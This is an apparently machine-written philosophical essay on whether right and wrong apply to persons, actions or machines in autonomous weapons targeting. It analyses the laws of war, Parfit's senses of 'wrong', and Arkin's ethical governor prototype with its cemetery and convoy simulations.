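# Right and wrong in autonomous targeting: judging actions, judging persons, and whether a machine can do wrong

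## Classifying a target, judging an action and judging an agent

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at whatever moves inside a set area once a commander turns it on. A weapon meant for use among civilians must be more selective, so it needs target classification, in which software assigns a detected person or object to a class, such as combatant or civilian, with a degree of certainty. Whether it would be right to attack is a further question. Philosophers disagree about how to answer it, and about whether "right" and "wrong" could apply to the person under attack, the attack itself, the machine, or only the people who deployed it.

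Take an invented case. A weapon's camera picks up a man beside a wall, and its software returns the label "combatant, 96 per cent". He may be asleep. He may be surrendering, with his hands up, or he may be firing a rifle. Assume that the classifier works from his uniform and equipment, so that the label reads the same in each version. Four statements are then easy to run together:

- He is a combatant.
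- Attacking him now is permissible.
- Whoever attacks him is blameworthy.
- Whoever attacks him is cruel.

The label bears directly only on the claim that he is a combatant, and it gives only a probability that this is true. If the figure is accurate, about four in every hundred people who receive the label are not combatants. A soldier who raises his hands to surrender is also still a soldier, so the label can be correct for a man whom nobody may attack. Any of the remaining statements can also be true when another is false. If he is firing, it may be permissible to shoot him, but the person who does so may still be cruel, for example because he has waited all week to watch someone die. A gunner who shoots the surrendering man because smoke hid his hands has done something impermissible, though few would blame him. A gunner who shoots him because he didn't bother to look is to blame, but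 is better described as careless than cruel.

Labelling someone a "combatant" is also not enough to select them as a target, because the label corresponds to only one of the criteria involved. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes target selection in military doctrine as a process with several stages, in which operational, legal and other criteria narrow a pool of candidates.

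### Three rules of war

The law of armed conflict treats the man differently depending on whether he is sleeping, surrendering or firing, mostly because of three of its rules.

The rule of distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants or at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks when a person's status is in doubt. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that the protocol also obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

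Under the proportionality rule, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, contrasts this legal test with the philosopher Jeff McMahan's broader moral test, which weighs all the moral good an action achieves against all that is morally bad about it.

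The law also protects combatants who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines them as combatants who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. Nobody may attack them as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

So the firing man is a lawful target and the surrendering man is not. The law also lets a soldier shoot the sleeping man, because ordinary sleep is not on the list. But this does not settle whether shooting him is morally permissible. Many philosophers would first ask whether he is liable to attack, meaning that he has done something that makes an attack no wrong to him.

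The law does not define "doubt" numerically, and it is unclear whether 96 per cent is enough. A paper on this "suspected combatant problem" in the programme of the British International Studies Association's conference (BISA, 2026) argues that too low a standard of certainty leads to widespread unjustifiable killing, while too high a standard keeps combatants from fighting effectively, which is also morally bad if their cause is just. Critics of autonomous weapons tend to want a high standard, but *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that they demand more of these weapons than the rule of distinction does. The 96 per cent figure may also be less informative than it seems. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) objects to treating reliability as one simple measure, since it depends heavily on context and on the user. A classifier that scored 96 per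 cent against uniformed troops in open desert might do far worse in a town where many civilians wear surplus army jackets.

### The act and the person

In *Ethics* (1973), the American philosopher William Frankena distinguishes deontic judgments from aretaic ones. Deontic judgments are about actions or kinds of action, and use predicates of duty such as right, wrong, permissible, forbidden and obligatory. Aretaic judgments are about persons, motives and traits of character, and use predicates such as virtuous, cruel and honest. Both kinds are moral predicates, meaning that they ascribe a moral property to something.

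"Blameworthy" is harder to place, and it is safer to treat it separately, as meaning a fitting target of blame for a particular action. Frankena classes it as aretaic, together with "responsible", and his examples of aretaic judgments include "You deserve to be punished". That makes sense insofar as we blame persons, but a decent gunner can be to blame for one careless afternoon without having a bad character. Blameworthiness is also distinct from the wrongness of the action, as the gunner in the smoke shows.

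Frankena also sets aside nonmoral uses of "good", "right" and "ought". A car can be good, a carpenter ought to build a bookcase with nails rather than sticky tape, and a football coach may do the right thing by ordering a punt. An engineer who remarks that the classifier "should have" returned a lower figure, or that the weapon "did the right thing" in a trial, may be using the words in this nonmoral sense. If so, nothing follows about whether a machine can act rightly in the moral sense.

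Frankena's division leaves open whether the two kinds of moral judgment depend on each other. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought an act can be right even if the person doing it has a rotten motive. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) held that we have a duty to do certain things, but never a duty to do them from certain motives. In his example, a man pays a debt only because he fears the legal consequences. Some people would deny that he has done what is right, since there is nothing morally admirable in it. Ross answered that they are confusing "right", which describes the thing done, with "morally good", which describes the motive. This is why one can say "he is a morally good man" but not "he is a right man". It follows that someone can do a right act from a bad motive, or a wrong act from a good one.

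Ross gave two arguments for keeping motives out of duty. The first starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can". People cannot call up a motive at a moment's notice, so they cannot have a duty to act from one here and now; the most they can do is cultivate it for the future. The second is a regress. Suppose a soldier's duty is to spare a prisoner out of a sense that sparing him is his duty. The soldier is then moved by the thought that his duty is just to spare the prisoner. But that thought is false according to the theory, which says his duty is to spare the prisoner out of a certain motive. If he corrects the thought to match the theory, the corrected thought needs a further clause about motive, and so on without end.

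Neither argument is decisive. In *The Right and the Morally Good*, a commentary on Ross's first chapter, Crisp (2007) observes that some people already have the good motive, and that the first argument does not show that these people have no duty to act from it. In reply to the regress argument, Crisp distinguishes the full account of what someone's duty is from the thought that moves a person to do it. A virtue theorist can coherently hold that we have a duty to help others out of concern for them, and that we should not be thinking about duty while we help. These replies show only that Ross has not ruled out the view that motives matter to rightness.

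Moral worth is the credit an action earns for being done for the right reasons, so the actions of a machine with no motives or reasons of its own presumably have none. If Ross is correct that an act's rightness does not depend on its motive, the machine can still do the right act. But if an act is right only when done for the right reasons, the machine cannot do a right act, however well it picks its targets.

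Ross also noted that an act can be right without being a duty. When a person ought to do one of several acts, each of them is right, but no particular one is a duty. Permission to attack is likewise weaker than an obligation to attack, so a soldier who may shoot the firing man need not have a duty to do so.

### The facts and the evidence

Suppose the man is one of the four in a hundred. He is a farmer in an army-surplus jacket who carries the rifle to shoot foxes, and the autonomous weapon kills him. Was the attack permissible? The British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong", and two of them matter most for targeting. *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (Bazargan 2014) quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if someone who knew every morally relevant fact would be doing wrong, in the ordinary sense, by performing it. For the evidence-relative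 sense, imagine instead that the person holds whatever beliefs the evidence decisively supports, and that these beliefs are correct. The act is wrong in this sense if it would be ordinarily wrong under those conditions. An act can be permissible in either sense too.

Bazargan uses Michael Otsuka's case of the Mistaken Resident to illustrate an act that is wrong on the facts. A serial killer is loose in a small town. His identical twin, whom nobody there knows about, knocks on a door one night to ask for directions, and the frightened resident shoots him. The twin had done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, so the shooting is wrong in the fact-relative sense. It was permissible on her evidence, and she is not culpable.

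*Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives an example of an act that is wrong on the evidence. Someone snatches candy from a baby for fun and throws it in the dirt. The candy contains a deadly poison, so on the facts he has saved the child's life. But he had no evidence of any poison, so on the evidence he did wrong.

The same essay doubts that these are really different senses of "wrong". It considers whether there is only one sense, with people merely asking whether an act would be wrong given only certain information. It abandons this idea because whether a promise binds depends on whether the promiser made it freely, so it is hard to say what anyone ought to do given only that she promised. The essay ends without a satisfactory solution. Whether or not these senses differ, the claim that an attack was permissible is incomplete until the speaker says whether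 the facts or the evidence decide it.

Chapa argues that whether to judge an action by the evidence or by the facts depends on the purpose of the judgment. He imagines a commander choosing between two attacks that would achieve the same objective, which is worth ten noncombatant deaths but not a hundred. The evidence indicates that attack A will kill ten noncombatants and attack B a hundred, so the commander orders A. For reasons nobody could have foreseen, A kills a hundred, and B would have killed ten. Attack A was therefore permissible on the evidence but impermissible on the facts, and the reverse is true of B. Chapa holds that we should use the evidence to judge whether the commander is to blame, and the facts to judge how justly the harms fell. Critics object that a fact-relative standard cannot guide anyone, since no commander has all the facts. Chapa accepts this difficulty but replies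 that the two standards are connected, because commanders who predict better will usually cause less harm. He concludes that armed forces have an obligation to improve their predictions.

Judging an attack by an autonomous weapon also requires deciding whose evidence counts, and when. The Lieber Institute's article mentions loitering munitions, which circle in the air and may strike hours or days after activation, potentially miles away. If the target surrenders in the meantime, the attack may be permissible given what the commander knew at launch but impermissible given what the camera recorded a second before impact. Treating the launch and the strike as separate acts avoids the contradiction, but leaves open whose act the strike was.

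A person can be blameless and still bear some responsibility. Bazargan holds that the resident bears a little, because she was in a position to know that shooting anyone is morally risky. In his view, a woman who answers her phone, unaware that someone has rigged it to set off a bomb, bears none. An officer who switches on a weapon with a known error rate of four in a hundred seems more like the resident.

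### Two senses of "autonomous"

Whether the strike could be the machine's own act depends partly on what "autonomous" means. The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed the ethical governor, software that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and permits or suppresses it. In *A Roboticist's Perspective on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Arkin (2017) warns that roboticists and philosophers use "autonomous" differently. To a roboticist, he writes, autonomy means delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed beforehand. The machine attacks without a human initiating or confirming the attack, but a commander has still given it a mission, and any lethal action must serve that mission. To a philosopher, autonomy involves moral agency and free will.

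Philosophers mean much more by autonomy than roboticists do, as Frankena's account of morality shows. He says morality aims at rational self-guidance, in which mature people make their own decisions and are encouraged to think out for themselves the principles behind them. The sentry gun is autonomous in the roboticist's sense, but it does not guide itself in this way. Sari doubts that targeting is ever even fully delegated to the machine, since candidates are narrowed in several stages and neither identifying nor selecting targets is fully automated.

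*Warfare* reserves a category, "a loop of its own", for a machine with something akin to moral agency, and states that no such machine exists yet. A moral agent can act on moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. The signs *Warfare* suggests for recognizing such a machine are somewhat loose. One of them is debating the merits of actions with logical reasoning, which chatbots now do routinely, and few people would consider that enough to make a chatbot a moral agent.

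Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar line across the ethics of AI as a whole, separating questions about AI systems as objects, tools that people make and use, from questions about them as subjects, where the ethics is for the systems themselves. An autonomous weapon is an object in this sense. Whether it is ever a subject too is disputed, and the answer depends on whether moral predicates apply to the person targeted, the act, the agent or some combination of these, and on whether they can apply to a machine's action. Suppose the man by the wall has his hands up and the weapon fires anyway. One answer is that the machine has done something wrong, even if no one is to blame. Another is that a machine, like a landslide, cannot do wrong, and that if there was a wrong, it was somebody's decision to send the weapon.

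## How Arkin's ethical governor decides whether a lethal action is permitted

Programmers who write software to permit some attacks and block others must apply words like "forbidden" to something definite, such as a person, a place or an action. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe an early prototype, which they tested in a simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It has few enough rules that one can follow a proposed attack through them step by step. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

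The governor sits between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the motors and weapons that would carry them out. Its designers named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. They describe it as a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before any lethal act. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the US Army Research Office, which funded the work, Arkin (2009) describes the aim as an artificial "conscience". The comparison is loose, since a conscience sometimes prompts people to act, while the governor can only allow, alter or stop what the controller has proposed.

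### Why Arkin expected robots to do better than soldiers

Arkin built the governor because he thought robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. He does not expect them to be perfect. The standard he sets, as Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, explains, is the actual conduct of human soldiers, and he gives six reasons why a machine might exceed it:

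- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
- Engineers will eventually give it better sensors than human eyes and ears.
- It can do without the fear and anger that cloud soldiers' judgment.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin mentions the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where this probably played a part.
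- It can combine information from more sources, faster, before it fires.
- In a mixed team it could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might discourage them.

For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relies mostly on a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Among the marines, 60 per cent did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

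These figures show that soldiers often fall short, but not that a robot would do better. Arkin's strongest reason for expecting it to do better seems to be the one about self-protection, because it needs no new technology, only a commander willing to lose the machine. His reasons about sensors and information are predictions, and he lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

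A robot's lack of emotion has drawbacks as well as benefits. Arkin cites US Army interviews with 400 men in the Second World War, of whom only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, though 80 per cent had had the chance. He takes this to illustrate how hard it is to make people fight. But reluctance to kill presumably also spares some people whom the law allows soldiers to kill, and a robot has no such reluctance. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner concede that some readers may see the lack of compassion as a serious deficit. They reply that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion for the wounded and for civilians, so a robot that obeys them exhibits it too. This plausibly describes what the robot does, but "compassionate" usually describes a character or a motive, and a robot can obey a rule that protects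 the wounded without having either.

Arkin also proposed a limited role for such robots. The World (2013) reported that he expected them to accompany troops on specialized missions, such as countering snipers or clearing buildings, rather than replace soldiers one for one. He intended them for total war, not for places with high concentrations of civilians.

As part of the same Army project, Arkin's group ran an online survey about lethal robots, which closed in 2007. He reports that 56 per cent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, and that 66 per cent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. Respondents blamed robots less than any other party for lethal errors, but 40 per cent still held an autonomous robot responsible for its errors to a significant or very significant extent, which suggests that philosophers are not the only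 people who would blame a machine. The typical respondent was a well-educated young man from America or Western Europe who liked technology, and only 11 per cent were women, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion.

### Ethical responses and certain classes

The governor's formal notation starts with what the robot does. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the robot's response to a situation, and P is the set of all its possible responses. Some of these are lethal. Arkin writes P_l-ethical for the subset of lethal responses that satisfy a set of rules, C. Lethal responses outside this subset are unethical, and the design requirement is that the robot never carries one out. The governor meets the requirement with a mapping:

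- If the proposed lethal response ρ belongs to P_l-ethical, it goes through unchanged.
- If it does not, the governor replaces it with ø, the null response, and the robot does not fire.

Arkin and colleagues, in the 2012 paper, also allow the governor to substitute some other acceptable response for the unethical one.

"Ethical" therefore means "satisfies the rules in C". Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of university slides on Arkin's 2009 book, quotes the full definition. The rules come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are orders that tell forces when they may or must fight on a particular mission. A lethal response could satisfy all the rules and still be morally wrong. A governor that follows the law would not block shooting the sleeping man by the wall, whether or not he is morally liable to attack.

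A second moral assumption in the notation is that only lethal responses can be unethical, so holding fire never counts as unethical. Suppose the man by the wall is about to shoot a family and the weapon could stop him. Many people would say that doing nothing would be wrong, but the mapping cannot represent that judgment.

The governor handles target classification separately. The robot's perceptual system describes each potential target as a pair (p, λ), where p is a perceptual class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ (lambda) is the degree of certainty. For the man by the wall, the pair would be (combatant, 0.96). The governor compares λ with a threshold τ (tau), and Briggs gives the rule that whenever λ is less than τ, the response is null. The man therefore remains a possible target if τ is 0.95, but not if it is 0.98. Someone has to set τ for each class before the mission, and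 in doing so decides how many mistaken killings to risk.

Below the threshold, the robot could also act to become more certain, presumably by something like a second look. In either case, the pair (p, λ) contains no moral predicate. The notation labels responses as "ethical" or "unethical" and labels what the robot perceives by class.

### The four checks

The governor runs its checks only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. A separate component, the responsibility advisor, handles the last condition before the mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes its design.

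In each cycle, the software turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into short logical statements, for example that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where the mission allows attacks) or that it is near a medical facility. It then tests the stored rules against these statements. Rules from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and nobody can change them without a special two-key permission. Rules of engagement for the current mission go into short-term memory. Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. The checks come in this order:

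1. **Discrimination.** The robot must have classified the target with sufficient certainty. If it has not, there is no attack.
2. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition must come out false. A single true one blocks the attack.
3. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must come out true. If none does, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
4. **Proportionality.** The software must find a weapon and a release position that violate no prohibition and keep the expected collateral damage within a limit. If it finds none, the governor suppresses the attack.

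The third check makes the governor stricter than the law. After an attack passes the second check, a comment in the published algorithm reads "permission given", but the robot still does not fire unless the rules of engagement require it to. The governor therefore excludes Ross's category of acts that are right without being duties. This takes discretion away from the machine and gives it to whoever writes the obligations. One obligation in the prototype is to engage enemy convoys, which is so broad that the third check would rarely prevent an attack on one.

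The governor's decision also depends on what the rules mention. Unless a rule refers to what the man by the wall is doing, the governor will treat him the same whether he is asleep or firing.

The software checks proportionality by searching through weapons and release positions. It begins with the most effective weapon and considers the positions from which it could release that weapon and still neutralize the target. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition, estimates the damage and casualties for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is still too high for the importance of the target, the software repeats the search with a less effective weapon. The 2009 algorithm goes straight from optimizing proportionality to the attack, although the accompanying text explains that a failed search stops the attack. The 2012 version adds this stopping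 condition to the algorithm.

Arkin and his co-authors base this search on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older principle of double effect excuses harm to innocent people if it is an unintended side effect and proportionate. Walzer's version adds that the attacker must also try to reduce that harm as far as possible. The search meets this requirement only in part, because it stops at the first weapon that has an acceptable position. It minimizes harm for that weapon but does not check whether a less effective one would harm fewer people.

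### How much collateral damage a target is worth

The limit in the fourth check comes from a table. It grades the military necessity of a target from 1 (low) to 5 (high). For each grade, it marks four levels of collateral damage (none, low, medium and high) as permissible or forbidden, which gives these limits:

| Military necessity of the target | Worst collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
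| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

A target of necessity 2 thus justifies low collateral damage at most. Levels 3 and 4 are identical, but this matters little because Arkin and colleagues call the values purely hypothetical. A more serious problem is that the bottom row, necessity 5, permits even high damage, and the table has no category above "high". Other prohibitions still apply, but under the table alone, no number of civilian deaths would be excessive for a sufficiently important target, whereas the legal rule of proportionality contains no such exemption.

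In the prototype's table, "permissible" and "forbidden" describe a combination of a target's importance and the damage the software expects, not the target alone. Both labels are evidence-relative because the software can use only its estimate of the damage.

### The cemetery and the taxi

The 2009 paper presents two simulated missions. In both, an unmanned aircraft flies a set route and may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only in two kill zones. No high-priority targets are known to be in the area, so the military necessity is 2. The researchers had the controller propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to evaluate.

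In the first mission, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. It classifies them correctly with high confidence, and the controller proposes an attack. But the governor has a prohibition derived from the legal protection of cultural property, and the researchers count the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The prohibition therefore applies, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason to a human commander.

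A real event in Afghanistan in 2006 closely resembles this one. CBS News reported on an aerial photograph, taken that July, of Taliban insurgents gathered in a cemetery. According to NBC News, Army officers wanted to fire missiles at them from a Predator drone, but rules of engagement that protect cemeteries prevented it. The US military confirmed that it had considered attacking and had concluded that the group was on cemetery grounds and probably holding a funeral.

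The soldiers would have received the same label if the aircraft had met them on an open road, but there the attack would have gone on to the next check. So even in this simple program, a correct and confident classification does not settle whether an attack is permissible. Some people would object to the attack because of the mourners, but the prohibition does not refer to them. It would have protected the soldiers just as well if they had been in the cemetery with no funeral taking place.

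In the second mission, the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy in the other kill zone, with a hospital just to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. At first, no prohibition applies and the obligation to engage enemy convoys does, so the software searches for a proportionate attack. Some release positions would damage the hospital, which violates a prohibition. Others would damage the apartment building, which is too much collateral damage for this target. The software selects a position that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the attack, although the taxi's occupants may die.

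Arkin and colleagues call this the "ethical" release position. By the governor's rules, it is ethical only if a possible death in the taxi counts as low collateral damage, since necessity 2 permits nothing higher. People made that judgment when they filled in the table and decided what its categories covered. And because the search stops at the first acceptable weapon, it did not test whether the aircraft's less powerful missiles could have spared the taxi too. Those missiles might have been more likely to miss the convoy, and then the question would be how much risk of failure an attacker should accept to protect the people in the taxi.

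The governor also protects the cemetery and the hospital differently. It ruled out any attack on the soldiers because they were near the cemetery. The convoy was near the hospital, but the governor ruled out only attacks that would damage the hospital.

The damage estimate can be wrong. Suppose the taxi is a minibus, and eight people die where the software estimated one death. The governor's permission was correct on the evidence, and the governor has no further role once the weapon is released. Arkin and colleagues designed another component for such cases, the ethical adaptor, which compares the observed damage with the estimate. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the software raises a variable called "guilt". As the variable rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. In one simulation, a robot helicopter predicted no harm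 to civilians from a bomb that killed two. Arkin and colleagues say clearly that the robot feels nothing. They also scale the variable down on missions of high military necessity, so the same two deaths can add less "guilt" on those missions. This may be sensible in a device for restricting weapons, though it would be strange in real guilt.

### What two simulations can show

The simulations were meant to test feasibility, and they are good evidence that a program can apply coded rules to a proposed attack, stop the attack when a rule forbids it, and look for a less harmful way to carry it out. The cemetery case is especially clear, because the controller would otherwise have attacked.

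The two chosen cases cannot show how often the governor would be right. Nobody put soldiers through the same missions for comparison, so the results are not evidence for or against Arkin's larger claim that robots could outperform people. The figures for the weapons' effects and the values in the necessity table were hypothetical. With a different blast radius, the software might have found no acceptable position beside the hospital, or found one that spared the taxi.

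Most importantly, the researchers assumed that the robot could classify its targets accurately and estimate its own uncertainty, which they called a major assumption. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supplied the relevant information in advance. In 2012, Arkin and his co-authors wrote that such discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they believed that machines could ultimately exceed human performance. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains, critics' core objection is still that autonomous weapons will not reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The prototype cannot answer that objection, because if the perceptual system labels the farmer in the army-surplus jacket as a combatant with a certainty of 0.96, the governor will treat that label as correct.

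In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose to simulate many variants of the convoy scenario and score how a weapon behaves in each. A score of 0 would mean that the proposed use is illegal and 1 that it only just meets the law, with letters added for going beyond the law, such as an A for double intention. Many variants would be much better evidence than one, but the paper reports no results.

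### The missing action and the changed label

The verbal description of the cultural-property rule prohibits attacks on cultural property. However, the logical formula that the software evaluates, "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", refers only to a target and a place and does not mention an attack.

By itself, the formula describes a situation in which nobody need have done anything wrong. It is true whenever the robot has identified enemy soldiers standing near a landmark, even if no one proposes to shoot them. The rest of the program makes it work as a prohibition. The formula is stored in a record of type "Prohibition", which the governor consults only when the controller has proposed a lethal response. Since the proposed action is always of this sort, the programmers could leave it out of the formula.

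Leaving the action out of the formula was a reasonable shortcut in a prototype, and a later programmer could add it. But someone who saw only the formula might think the rule condemned the soldiers, or their presence in the cemetery. The formula also differs from the legal rule it encodes. A single rifle shot at a soldier near a museum need not be an attack on the museum, yet the formula would block it.

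When a prohibition has blocked an attack, the algorithm checks whether a previously identified target has surrendered or been wounded. If so, it changes his status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. In law, however, he is still a combatant, though one who is *hors de combat*. The 2012 version adds "hors de combat" in a comment but still changes his status to noncombatant. The published algorithm also has no step for reversing this if he loses his legal protection, for example by trying to escape.

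The governor relabels the target only after refusing the attack, so the new label cannot be the reason for the refusal, and some prohibition must already have blocked the attack. Normally this would be a rule against attacking people who have surrendered or are wounded, which requires evidence that the label "combatant" does not provide. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* notes that critics worry about whether machines can reliably distinguish combatants who are *hors de combat* from those whom soldiers may attack, and combatants from civilians. But any other prohibition would lead to the same branch. If a wounded soldier were at the funeral, the governor would refuse the attack because of the cemetery, and only afterwards register his wound and relabel him.

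So when the man by the wall raises his hands, the prototype can record the change in two ways. A prohibition can rule out attacking him now, even though he is still a combatant. The algorithm can also reclassify him, as if surrendering had made him a different kind of person.

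## The view that only actions are right or wrong

Someone who thinks that only actions are right or wrong will look for the moral judgment in Arkin's prohibition on attacking a man who has surrendered. Changing his label to "noncombatant" will seem like bookkeeping at best. But the view comes in two versions:

- **The strong claim:** no moral predicate applies to persons. Nobody is cruel, innocent, blameworthy or liable to attack, and only what people do has moral properties.
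- **The weak claim:** deontic predicates, such as "wrong" and "forbidden", apply only to actions. Persons can still be cruel or innocent.

No philosopher writing about targeting seems to have defended the strong claim, so it is best treated as a view that people might slide into. Vranas (2009) probably comes nearest. In *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, he argues that we are almost never justified in judging a person good, bad or intermediate, because most people would behave deplorably in many situations and admirably in many others, and we rarely know enough about a particular person to show that they are an exception. If he is right, engineers have an excellent reason to keep the label "bad man" out of targeting software, since they would almost never have enough evidence to apply it, but his argument does not show that "bad" is the wrong sort of word for a person.

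### The case for judging only actions

To forbid something is to require that somebody not do it, so it has to be something a person could do. Shooting and trespassing are things a person could do, but a man is not. "He is forbidden" sounds unfinished until the speaker adds what he may not do, or what others may not do to him, and then the forbidden thing is an action. Phrases that seem to be exceptions can be treated the same way. A "legitimate target" is someone it is permissible to attack, and a person is "obliged" to hold fire when holding fire is obligatory for that person. The formula in Arkin's cemetery rule looked odd as a prohibition because it had terms for soldiers and a landmark but none for an attack.

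Formal work on machine ethics follows the same pattern. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) turns the doctrine of double effect into a test of an autonomous agent's action in a particular situation at a particular time. Among other conditions, the net good of the action must exceed a set amount, and the agent must intend only the good effects. The paper treats killing an innocent person as intrinsically wrong, so a victim's innocence counts as a reason against the action.

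Another argument is that whether it is permissible to kill someone can change within a minute. It is permissible to shoot the man by the wall while he is firing at noon, but not a few seconds later, when he has dropped the rifle and raised his hands. McMahan gives a subtler example in *Individual Liability in War*. An officer orders a soldier to do something wrong and threatens to kill him if he refuses. If the soldier could defend himself almost as well after refusing, he may not kill the officer first. Once the soldier has refused and the officer tries to carry out the threat, the soldier is clearly justified in killing him.

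A quick change in permissibility is weak evidence that permissibility belongs to actions rather than persons. Someone can be sober at nine and drunk by midnight, and "drunk" still describes the person. The argument is stronger if we consider a single moment. While the man is firing, it may be permissible to shoot him with a rifle but impermissible to drop a bomb that would also kill the family in the house behind him. If permissibility were a simple property of the man, like his height, he would both have it and lack it. There is no contradiction if permissibility is a property of actions, which the shot has and the bombing lacks.

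Finally, one might worry that a machine that judged persons would be passing sentence on them. A court hears people before it condemns them for what they have done. A weapon that sorted people by whether they deserve to die would condemn them without a hearing, whereas a weapon that checks proposed attacks seems to condemn nobody.

This is a good objection to machines that judge desert, but it doesn't cover every moral judgment about a person. McMahan (2005) separates desert from liability in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*. If someone deserves to be killed, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody has to die. If he is merely liable, there is no such reason, and it would be better if nobody were killed. A soldier who shoots an attacker because there is no other way to stop him need not think the attacker deserves it.

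### Cruelty, blame, innocence and rights

These arguments support the weak claim, but the strong claim goes much further. The gunner who has waited all week to watch someone die is cruel, even though his shot at the firing man may be permissible. The shot is outwardly the same as one fired reluctantly, and his cruelty lies in what he wants. He would be just as cruel if his replacement arrived a minute early and he never fired. This suggests that "cruel" doesn't describe only acts, and that a cruel person is not just someone who does cruel things. Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, holds that virtue and vice consist largely in what people care about, so that someone who doesn't care whether others live or die is severely vicious.

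People who think that an act's rightness is independent of its motive especially need terms for judging persons, because their judgment of whether the act is right doesn't account for bad motives. In a parallel dispute about discrimination, Thomsen's *No Disrespect* rejects the theory that disrespect is what makes discrimination morally bad. One of his challenges is a competing thesis, that disrespect bears on the character and blameworthiness of the person who discriminates. Someone who calls the cruel gunner's shot permissible can likewise add that the gunner is a cruel man, but not if they accept the strong claim.

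Claims about blameworthiness are also hard to translate into claims about right action. "He is blameworthy for the shot" does not mean "it would be right to blame him for it", because the second is a judgment about an act of blaming, and whether that act is right depends on more than whether he is blameworthy. It might be wrong to berate a careless gunner at his daughter's funeral, even though he is still to blame. *The Morality of Reputation and the Judgment of Others* argues that, outside a fairly narrow range of cases, it is always wrong to think badly of people even if they are bad. Many readers will find this too charitable, but it is not a contradiction, as it would be if "bad" meant "such that it is right to think badly of them".

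Innocence is a harder case, because in writing about war the word often means little more than "not liable to attack". But a child asleep in the house behind the wall is innocent whether or not anyone has proposed an attack. Her innocence also helps to explain why attacking her would be wrong, which it could not do if "she is innocent" meant only that an attack would be wrong. And a person can be innocent even when killing them is not wrong. McMahan allows that killing an innocent person to avert a disaster may be justifiable, although it would still wrong the victim.

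Rights are the most promising moral concept for someone who wants to talk only about actions. According to McMahan, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks that a right consists entirely in moral constraints on other people. On this view, the child's right not to be killed is a fact about what other people may do. But the right can't simply mean that killing her is impermissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one workman. Diverting it may be permissible, but the workman keeps his right not to be killed, which explains the common intuition that people harmed in this way have a claim to compensation.

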